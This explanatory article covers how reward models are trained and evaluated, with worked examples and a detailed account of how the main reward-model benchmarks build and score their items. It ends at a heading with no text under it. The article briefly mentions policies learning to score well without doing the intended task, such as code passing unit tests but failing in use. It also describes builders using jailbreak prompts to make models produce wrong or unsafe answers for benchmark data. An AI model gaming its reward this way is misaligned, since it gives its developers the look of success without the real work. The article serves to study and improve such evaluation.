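# Reward model benchmarks, ground-truth reward, and which ranking errors do harm

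## Reward models, ground-truth reward and ranking accuracy

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to express how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and other language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since a bad reward model can spoil the training, developers test reward models separately, mostly on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts for which someone has already decided which of several answers is best. The usual benchmark score is the share of prompts on which the reward model gives that answer the top score.

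The benchmark score assumes a ground-truth reward, a function that gives the true quality of each answer. A benchmark counts every departure from its ranking as an equally bad mistake. But people can rarely observe the ground-truth reward, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in a simplified setting, some mistakes do not harm training and a few speed it up. Distinguishing the harmful mistakes from the rest is hard, and even stating the problem requires some formal setup.

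### Why the reward is learned

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system tries things, gets a number (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. It works best where somebody can write the reward down, as with points in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks where nobody can, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and if that function only roughly captures what the designer wants, the robot may learn to score well without doing it.

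The same problem arises with text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Most readers will have an opinion, but no formula determines the answer.

People can often recognise a good answer without being able to write one, let alone write a rule for scoring it, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons why preference data works. People comparing two answers also don't have to invent a scale. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They found that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores "in some domains", and equally useful for learning. The qualification matters because they studied simulated robots and Atari games, not written answers.

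The other reason to use a reward model is that it saves human time. In principle a person could score every attempt, but reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The contractors in those experiments answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and a learned reward function covered the rest.

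### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same method to text. An early version appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people picked the best of four outputs. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), became the standard version.

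OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these (about 13,000 prompts) so that it would respond to instructions. For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs. This is an efficient way to collect judgements, because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers.

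The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer swapped out. Where the original layer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), the new one outputs a single score. To fit it, researchers need a formula linking scores to choices, and nearly everyone takes the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at its share of their combined strength. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the formula for a prompt x and two outputs becomes

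P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3, its chance is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

Training minimises −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, dispreferred)), averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair the model ranks correctly by a margin of 1 and 1.31 for a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same margin. Because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, training pushes the rewards of preferred and dispreferred outputs apart, quickly at first and then hardly at all.

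A score means little by itself, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, which is why OpenAI could shift its reward model so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Both outputs in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the training data also does not determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. Every answer has a fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between the annotator's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives a different model, known from the psychologist Thurstone's work in the 1920s.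 The choice between them is largely one of convenience and fit. Christiano and colleagues had already found that the plain formula underestimates human error, since it implies that errors vanish as the gap in quality grows. People make slips however obvious the answer, so they added a 10% chance of a random response.

With a reward model in hand, developers turn to a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the system under training: here, the language model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. One update works like this. The policy writes several answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with the policy's average and moves the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

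(score − average score) × (the direction that makes this output more likely).

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.475, so the update raises the probability of the last two answers and lowers that of the first two. The further an answer scores above the average, the more its probability rises. The common methods, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate the average and how they limit the size of each update.

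Many developers add a penalty for straying. They maximise

average score − β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving, and β = 0 removes the penalty. OpenAI applied it token by token, to limit what it called overoptimization of the reward model. The worry is easy to see: the reward model learned from a limited set of outputs, and the further the policy wanders from text of that kind, the less reason there is to trust the scores.

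### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can be useful without any policy training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from a language model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

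*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the output selected by best-of-N sampling beats a single ordinary draw from the same model at most N/(N+1) of the time, because an extra draw has a 1 in N+1 chance of being the best of all N+1. Four draws therefore allow a win rate of at most 80%, and quadrupling the number to sixteen raises the limit only to 94%. The paper also shows that log N − (N−1)/N, which the summarization researchers and others had used as the exact KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model, is an upper bound. For N = 4 the bound is about 0.64, so the selected outputs stay fairly close to the original model's distribution.

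Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them. Given the four answers above, best-of-N returns the one scored 0.7, and it would return the same answer if that score were 0.61 or 60. If the 0.7 were 60, however, the average would jump to about 15. The answer scored 0.6 would then fall below average, and policy gradient would lower its probability instead of raising it. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to a transformation that preserves order, a property they call order consistency. That is plainly enough for best-of-N but less clearly so for policy gradient, and the difference will matter for what a benchmark score can predict.

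### Ground-truth reward and proxy reward

The ground-truth reward, r_G, is the function that would score every output exactly as intended. The proxy reward, r_P, is whatever developers use in its place. Both take a prompt and an output and return a number, which theorists usually place between −1 and 1, though any bounded range would work. V_P is the average proxy reward of the policy's own outputs. A policy gradient method compares each score with this average.

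Learned reward models and programmatic checks are both proxies. Programmatic checks have joined human preferences as a major source of reward in recent years, but Shang and colleagues point out that these "verifiable" rewards also fall short of what their designers want. A checker for mathematics typically checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, and it can misread the answer's format. Unit tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as it should, cover only some inputs. Code that passes the tests but fails in use has a high proxy reward r_P and a low ground-truth reward r_G.

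For code or arithmetic, r_G would clearly be 1 if the output is entirely correct and 0 if not, but for a poem, or for advice on a difficult conversation with one's sister, we can only assume that r_G exists. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes it as common to assume that preferences arise from "an unobservable *ground-truth* reward function". Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, also list this as an assumption of RLHF, and add that r_G is not directly accessible. Christiano and colleagues made the assumption precise by saying that preferences are "generated by" a reward function if people prefer one piece of behaviour to another whenever its total reward is higher. They acknowledged that in situations where their method would be useful in practice, there is no such function to check against, so one can only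 look at the behaviour and judge it.

The assumption is still useful because it lets us ask how far r_P is from r_G, and whether raising V_P also raises the average ground-truth reward, which is the actual goal. Without something like r_G, calling the reward model wrong could only mean that it disagrees with a particular person on a particular day.

### Ranking accuracy

Since nobody can read off r_G, evaluators fall back on its order. A preference example consists of a prompt x, one preferred output y⁺, and K dispreferred outputs y₁⁻ to y_K⁻, where the ground-truth reward of y⁺ is higher than that of every other output. For a set S of such examples, Shang and colleagues define the ranking accuracy of a proxy reward as

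Acc(r_P; S) = (1/|S|) × Σ 𝟙{ max over k of r_P(x, y_k⁻) < r_P(x, y⁺) }.

The sum runs over the examples in S, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An example counts as correct only when the preferred output scores strictly higher than all K others, so a tie for first place counts as incorrect.

A reward model that scores K+1 outputs at random would rank each one first equally often, so the chance level is 1/(K+1). This is 50% for a pair and 25% with three dispreferred outputs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the four-output format partly to widen the gap between random guessing and the scores of strong models.

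Return to the answers with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and suppose that the annotators preferred the one with 0.6. Split into pairs, the example gives three comparisons:

| Comparison | Scores (preferred, dispreferred) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred against first | 0.6, 0.2 | correct |
| Preferred against second | 0.6, 0.4 | correct |
| Preferred against third | 0.6, 0.7 | incorrect |
| Preferred against all three | 0.6, highest rival 0.7 | incorrect |

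Pairwise accuracy is two out of three, but the example scores zero on the one-in-four test. Read as Bradley-Terry scores, 0.7 for the wrong answer and 0.6 for the right one imply that people would choose the wrong answer about 52% of the time. That is close to no preference, but the test penalizes it as much as a confident error.

The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose a benchmark has three dispreferred outputs per prompt and a reward model ranks 80% of all the pairs correctly. The model passes the one-in-four test on 80% of prompts if its errors are concentrated on as few prompts as possible, but on only 40% if they are spread out, one per prompt. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing K. Benchmarks published in 2026 still differ in how they count. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) takes pairwise accuracy as its main metric, and *RMGAP* (2026)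 reports pairwise and best-of-N accuracy separately. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) adds a stricter test in which the scores must reproduce the entire ranking. With four outputs, random scores would pass this test one time in 24 on average.

Ranking accuracy became the standard metric largely because it can be computed without knowing the values of r_G, even though r_G appears in its definition. An evaluator needs only a label for which output is better, which people can supply, as can a program when one answer is right and the others are wrong. A metric such as mean squared error would require a numerical true reward for every output. Rankings can also be compared directly between reward models, while raw scores cannot, because Bradley-Terry scores are defined only up to an additive constant and so have no common zero.

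OpenAI's researchers measured pairwise ranking accuracy in their 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. This test is useful for checking whether a reward model generalizes to new people, and it required only more labels.

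### Incorrect rankings and reward errors

Two kinds of mistake need separate names. An incorrect ranking is a preference example in which the reward model scores a dispreferred output at or above the preferred one. A reward error is any case in which r_P and r_G give an output different values. Every incorrect ranking involves at least one reward error, because if the two functions agreed on all the outputs in the example they would also agree on the order. The reverse does not hold, as some invented numbers for a single pair show:

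| Case | r_G (preferred, dispreferred) | r_P (preferred, dispreferred) | Ranking | Largest reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output overrated | 0.90, −0.80 | 0.95, 0.90 | correct | 1.70 |
| Everything shifted down | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.10, −0.30 | correct | 0.40 |
| Near-tie reversed | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.50 | incorrect | 0.02 |

In the first case, the reward model gives a terrible answer nearly full marks, yet the pair still counts as correct in ranking accuracy. Suppose the policy writes each of the two answers half the time. The good answer's ground-truth reward is then 0.85 above the policy's average, but its score from the reward model is only 0.025 above average. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the good answer 34 times more weakly, unless the training software rescales the scores. Razin and colleagues make the general point that accuracy depends only on the order of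 the outputs, not on how far apart their rewards are, which they measure as reward variance.

The shifted case shows that a reward error can be harmless. Both scores are off by 0.40, but so is the average, so the differences that drive a policy gradient update are the same as under r_G. Best-of-N would also select the same output. Of the three cases, only the reversed near-tie lowers the reward model's benchmark accuracy, and picking the wrong output there loses 0.02 of ground-truth reward.

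An actual benchmark provides the labels and the r_P column but not the r_G column, so the size of each reward error is unknown.

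## How the main benchmarks are built

The main benchmarks differ mostly in how their builders produced those labels, but the steps are the same. The builders collect prompts, obtain several answers to each, decide which answer is best, discard the doubtful cases, and set a rule for turning reward scores into a grade.

Five benchmarks have become a standard set for general-purpose reward models: RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE, all from 2024, and RewardBench 2, the considerably harder 2025 successor to RewardBench. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) evaluates on exactly these five. Researchers still report scores on the 2024 benchmarks, but newer reward models score far higher on them than the models originally tested.

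### RewardBench

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. Scores could not rise much above 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. In *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of answers in which one is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Each of the benchmark's 2,985 items has a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one, which the field usually calls "chosen" and "rejected".

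Most of the material came from existing test sets. The chat section uses AlpacaEval and MT Bench, two chatbot tests, and pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or an answer rated 10 with one rated 1. A harder chat section includes well-written answers to a slightly different question. In the safety section, the right response is a refusal for dangerous requests and a helpful reply for harmless requests that contain alarming words. The reasoning section pairs working code with a buggy copy, and a reference solution to a mathematics problem with a language model's failed attempt. People verified the chosen and rejected answers.

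The score is pairwise accuracy, averaged over sections so that the 1,431 reasoning pairs don't dominate the result. A fifth section, of older preference test sets, counts half as much as the others because its data is noisy. The best model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 overall, and one model already got 99.4% on the chat section.

A reward model can rank some of these pairs correctly from writing style alone. In the mathematics subset, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model that can tell the two kinds of writing apart doesn't need to check the algebra. Pairs of responses from a strong and a weak chatbot have the same problem, because the strong one also writes in a recognisable style.

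### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this shortcut by taking both answers from the same strong model, OpenAI's gpt-4o, except for harmful answers, which come from an uncensored version of Llama. In the paper's opening example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. Keeping the error and adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised it to 4.66. If these are read as Bradley-Terry scores, they imply that people would choose the padded wrong answer over the correct one 54% of the time.

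The researchers made wrong chat answers by using a jailbreak prompt to get gpt-4o to insert a factual error into its own correct answer. Human annotators then confirmed that the original was right and that the altered version contained the error. They started from 519 prompts, and the paper gives both 183 and 129 as the number that remained. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled many answers per prompt and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, using unit tests to check code and known solutions to check mathematics.

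They also varied the style. By default gpt-4o writes long answers with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The researchers had it strip the formatting from each answer, and then condense the plain version into a short one. With three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, each prompt yields nine comparisons:

- In three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style.
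- In three "easy" comparisons, the right answer is the more elaborate one.
- In three "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one.

The best model of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked 89.0% of the easy comparisons correctly, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The bias can also run against long answers. A model called SOLAR scored 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones, so it apparently penalised elaborate answers.

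These results no longer describe the best reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with at most 8 billion parameters on tens of millions of preference pairs. Their strongest, the 40M variant, scored 97.6, 96.9 and 93.5% on the three levels, and it still leads the comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The style bias seems to come largely from the training data. In the 2026 paper, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the older Skywork data scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4%, almost the same as Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model of that generation (88.9, 71.9 and 42.1%).

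### RMB

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argued in *RMB* that earlier benchmarks covered too few situations. People want a short answer when they ask for a summary but not necessarily when they ask for a story. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a flat refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for some care. The researchers defined 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and filled them with about 3,200 real user prompts, mainly from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

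Fourteen language models, chosen to range from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, wrote the answers. GPT-4 first listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then rated each answer on a five-point scale by how well it showed them. The researchers paired answers with different ratings, but left out pairs whose ratings differed by 2.5 or more because they would have been too easy. This gave them over 18,000 pairs.

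Using GPT-4 as the judge made that scale affordable, but it also tied the labels to GPT-4's preferences. Human annotators agreed with a sample of the labels 75 to 78% of the time. GPT-4o, which is closely related to the judge, topped the original table with an overall score of 73.8. That score could reflect good judgement or habits it shares with GPT-4, and the benchmark alone isn't enough to tell which. Skywork's 40M variant has since reached 89.3.

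RMB also added a best-of-N test. Each item has one winner and a list of at least two lower-rated answers, and the reward model must score the winner above all of them. Models that do fairly well on pairs can do badly on this test. On harmlessness, GPT-4o fell from 81.4% on pairs to 68.2% on lists, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66.1% to 29.9%.

### PPE

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that uses no language-model judges. Its two halves have different sources of ground truth.

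The first half consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that each of 20 models appeared about equally often, then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations before drawing the final set. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. Accuracy here is the share of votes, excluding ties, that the reward model predicts.

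Programs label the answers in the second half. The researchers took questions from five established tests of language models that come with automatic checks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (coding) and IFEval (following instructions). Four language models answered up to 500 questions from each test, 32 times per question. The wrong answers are therefore mistakes that the models made on their own, and the reward model has to compare one language model's answers to the same question, as it would in training.

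The researchers dropped any question whose 32 answers were all right or all wrong, because the reward model would have had nothing to choose between. With some exceptions, they also dropped questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers (three or fewer, or 29 or more, of the 32).

At the low end, the concern was that correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model that does not understand a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right letter after nonsensical reasoning, and a program that checks only the letter will mark the answer correct. A reward model that sensibly gave such an answer a low score would then be marked wrong. At the high end, the questions were too easy.

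This filter screens out lucky guesses better on some tests than on others. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would give about three correct answers out of 32, which is right at the cut-off. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about eight, enough to keep the question in. No reward model or judge in the paper's comparison got more than 63% of the GPQA pairs right, perhaps partly because some of the "correct" answers were lucky guesses.

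After filtering, 2,555 questions remained, with 81,760 answers. Frick and colleagues score this half in several ways. For pairwise accuracy, they draw five pairs per question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They also run best-of-N sampling on the stored answers, for every N from 1 to 32, and record how often the selected answer is correct. With a good reward model, this rate rises as N grows. If it starts to fall, the larger samples include wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

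In 2024 the best scores were 68.6% on the votes and 69% on the correctness pairs. The baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name prefers longer answers, scored 46% on the correctness pairs and 31% on the coding pairs. Skywork's 40M variant scored 79.8% on the votes and 87.2% on the correctness pairs.

### RewardBench 2

All the benchmarks described so far, except RMB and the Arena votes, took their prompts from tests that developers also use to grade finished language models. RM-Bench drew on the same pool as RewardBench. Malik and colleagues point out that this overlap can make a benchmark seem more useful than it is. For example, if a benchmark contains MATH questions, its scores may predict how well a trained language model does on MATH because of the shared questions, which would be little evidence of the reward model's value elsewhere.

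RewardBench 2 uses previously unpublished prompts. About 70% come from an unreleased part of WildChat, whose users had consented to the collection. The researchers sorted the prompts by quality and topic, compared them with twenty widely used tests to rule out overlap, and cut a first set of about 3,000 down to 1,865 by hand. This protection weakens over time because the prompts are now public and can end up in training data. Half of PPE has more durable protection because Frick and colleagues can always collect new Arena votes.

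Twenty language models wrote most of the answers. The variety matters because the researchers found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they grew out of, so a benchmark with answers from one family would give reward models of that family an advantage. In five of the six domains each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The domains differ in where the wrong answers come from and in who decides:

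| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | How the builders decide what is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary mistakes, plus answers from models told to make subtle errors | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers that break a stated constraint | A verifier function, a small program that tests the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary wrong solutions | Majority vote among many solutions, then a manual check of every item |
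| Safety | 450 | Answers that go along with a request they should refuse | GPT-4o applies a written rubric, then people check every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | The off-topic answers count as wrong, with no check of single items |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | The builders verify the answers by hand |

In the factuality domain, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The researchers then assembled groups of four answers and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which was the most accurate. They discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They also found that reward models had more trouble detecting ordinary mistakes than errors made on request. This counts against any benchmark built mainly from planted errors, including RM-Bench's chat section.

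Precise instruction following tests constraints such as "answer without the letter u". It is unclear whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint should beat a good answer that doesn't, so the researchers took all four answers to a prompt from the same model to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

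Safety had too few bad answers, the opposite of the problem in most domains, because most recent models refused correctly. The researchers therefore added older models and deliberately unguarded ones, and used simple jailbreaks on others. They also left out the categories of request where reasonable people disagree about what a chatbot should do.

The off-topic answers in Focus can be excellent in themselves. For one prompt about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the three wrong answers discuss the effect of the bombings on international relations, their environmental impact, and changes in American public opinion.

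### The Ties score

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model should prefer each of them to any wrong answer and should have little preference among the seven. Ordinary ranking accuracy doesn't measure the second requirement, so the score for Ties combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and the second checks whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread between the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers.

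Some invented scores show the difference, taking the margin from the lowest correct answer to the highest wrong one:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Spread among correct | Margin over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Both models rank every correct answer above brown, but only model A passes the test on the margin. Suppose a policy in training gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time. The average score under model A is 2.45, and a policy gradient update makes all three correct answers more likely. The average under model B is 2.275, so the update makes violet less likely although violet is correct. Malik and colleagues designed the score with margins in mind because they want training to push the policy towards correct answers more strongly than towards one favourite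 among them.

### One item from prompt to score

A WildChat user asked what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The builders' filters assigned the prompt to the math domain. Eight language models, several of them specialised in mathematics, each wrote five solutions to every prompt in this domain, for a total of 40 per prompt. The most common final answer became the reference, and a small Llama model compared each solution with it.

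The researchers then picked one solution that matched, whose answer was that the triangle is acute and scalene, and three that did not. The answer in all three wrong solutions was that the triangle is obtuse, and one contained the false claim that 80° is greater than 90°. A person checked the result, because automatic graders often make mistakes when answers differ in rounding, units or phrasing.

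The reward model being tested scores each of the four solutions separately, along with the prompt. Suppose it gives the correct solution 1.9 and the others 2.2, 0.4 and −1.0. The item counts as a failure because a wrong solution has the highest score.

Language models acting as judges instead either see all four answers and pick one, or rate each from 1 to 10, and the researchers report whichever method gives the better result. With ratings, a two-way tie for first place earns half a point, which is more lenient than the rule for ranking accuracy. The researchers allowed this because these judges often give several answers the same rating.

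The final grade is the plain average of the six domain scores, so an item counts for more in a smaller domain. Failing the triangle item lowers the math score by 1/183 of the maximum and the final grade by 0.09 points. An item in precise instruction following counts for 0.10 points of the final grade, and an item in Focus for 0.03.

### The 20-point drop and the current standing

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for instance, goes from 94.3 to 75.3. The change of format alone would produce much of the drop, since a model must now pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A reward model that gets 90% of pairs right will get between 70% and 90% of four-response items right if the pairs within them are equally difficult, and 73% if its errors are also independent. Some models fell further than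 the format can explain. InternLM2-20B-Reward dropped from 90.2 to 56.3, so the new items must be harder for at least that model.

The best models in the paper, together with the later 40M variant, did as follows:

| Model | Precise instructions | Math | Ties | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M variant | 67.8 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 86.5 |
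| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (as a judge) | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

Precise instruction following is the weakest domain by far. Only three of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored above 55% on it. This is surprising, because the labels come from a short program that gets every item right. Math is the next weakest domain for most reward models, but it is Gemini 2.5 Pro's strongest, presumably because that model can work out the problem before judging.

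In the newest comparison, *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a general language model, Qwen3.5-27B, a library of rubrics, checklists and checking tools to consult while judging. Its score on RewardBench 2 rose from 81.1 to 85.0, and to 86.0 with extra material for particular items. They compare this with 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2 but leave out the 40M variant, which scored 86.5, the highest of these figures.

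The order at the top means little, because some domains have so few items that chance in the choice of prompts alone gives the average a standard error of about one point. The table also doesn't show how the strongest current models would do as judges, since the GPT and Claude models in the 2026 comparison are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

Published averages are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because the domain does not fit its setup, and sets aside 100 items from each of the other domains for developing its method. Dropping Ties alone can change a ranking. In the full average, the model PGRM beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B 80.0 to 78.4, but over the other five domains it loses 78.2 to 79.5.

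*Beyond Length Scaling* reports a pairwise accuracy of 79.7 on RewardBench 2 for an older Skywork model, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues report a score of 71.8 for the same model. Most of the difference probably comes from how the scores are calculated.

### What agreement among benchmarks means

The benchmarks choose prompts and labels in different ways, but their scores are strongly correlated. Malik and colleagues compared the scores of 17 reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two halves of PPE, and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, where 1 would mean that scores on one benchmark rise in exact proportion to those on another. The correlation was lowest between RewardBench 2 and the Arena votes.

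These numbers look like strong evidence that all five tests measure the same thing. But three of the 17 reward models were bad on purpose. The researchers had trained them on preference data with flipped labels, and the worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below the 25 of random guessing. Any sensible benchmark will put such models at the bottom, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation by themselves. The paper prints the score of every model, so the calculation can be repeated with the other 14:

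| Pair of benchmarks | All 17 models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| RewardBench and PPE votes | 0.94 | 0.26 |

With only fourteen models, whose scores on the Arena votes all lie between 59.5 and 63.5%, any correlation is hard to detect. Still, the high figures mainly show that the benchmarks agree on which reward models are broken. They are much weaker evidence of whether two benchmarks would pick the same winner among decent reward models, which is the choice developers usually face.

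Liu, Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 31 leading open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average score on seven newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data. Models this similar will tend to score alike on any test. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench match less closely for other people's reward models than for their own, and they suspect that developers had been tuning their models to the first version.

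Results on a newer test, IF-RewardBench, suggest that a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. IF-RewardBench measures how well reward models rank answers by how closely they follow instructions. It compares each model's ranking with the correct one using Kendall's correlation, which is 0 for an unrelated order and 1 for an identical one. In figures compiled by Chen and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, which scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, gets 0.133, equivalent to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly if ties are ignored. Gemini 3 Flash gets 0.513, or about 76%.

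Two benchmarks can correlate perfectly even if neither agrees with the ground-truth reward. RewardBench and RM-Bench share prompts, and language models helped label both RMB and RewardBench 2. If a shared source ranks a worse answer above a better one, both benchmarks will count the same mistake as correct, and their scores will match more closely as a result.

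## What a preference label says about ground-truth reward

Every benchmark relies on the inference that if answer A is labelled better than answer B, A has the higher ground-truth reward. The inference fails if the labeller makes a mistake, or if people want different things and there is no single correct order. How often it fails depends on who or what produced the label.

### Human votes

The case for human votes is that r_G is supposed to capture human preferences. When people choose between two answers to their own question, their vote measures those preferences about as directly as possible. Frick and colleagues add that a large pool of voters keeps a benchmark from fitting any one person's taste.

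People who ask a question are often badly placed to judge the answer. Someone who wants Schrödinger's cat explained may not notice that the explanation confuses superposition with entanglement, but an expert would. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If there is one ground truth, one of the groups is wrong about each of those pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, with a tie as one of the possible verdicts.

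Some disagreement among annotators comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, which a better procedure can reduce. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told its annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and the share of unanimous judgements about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

There is no standard error rate for human labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to look for suspicious labels in several training datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, although people had labelled all three. Some flagged labels may be correct, and a rate close to 50% may reflect the program as much as the labels.

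### Automatic verifiers

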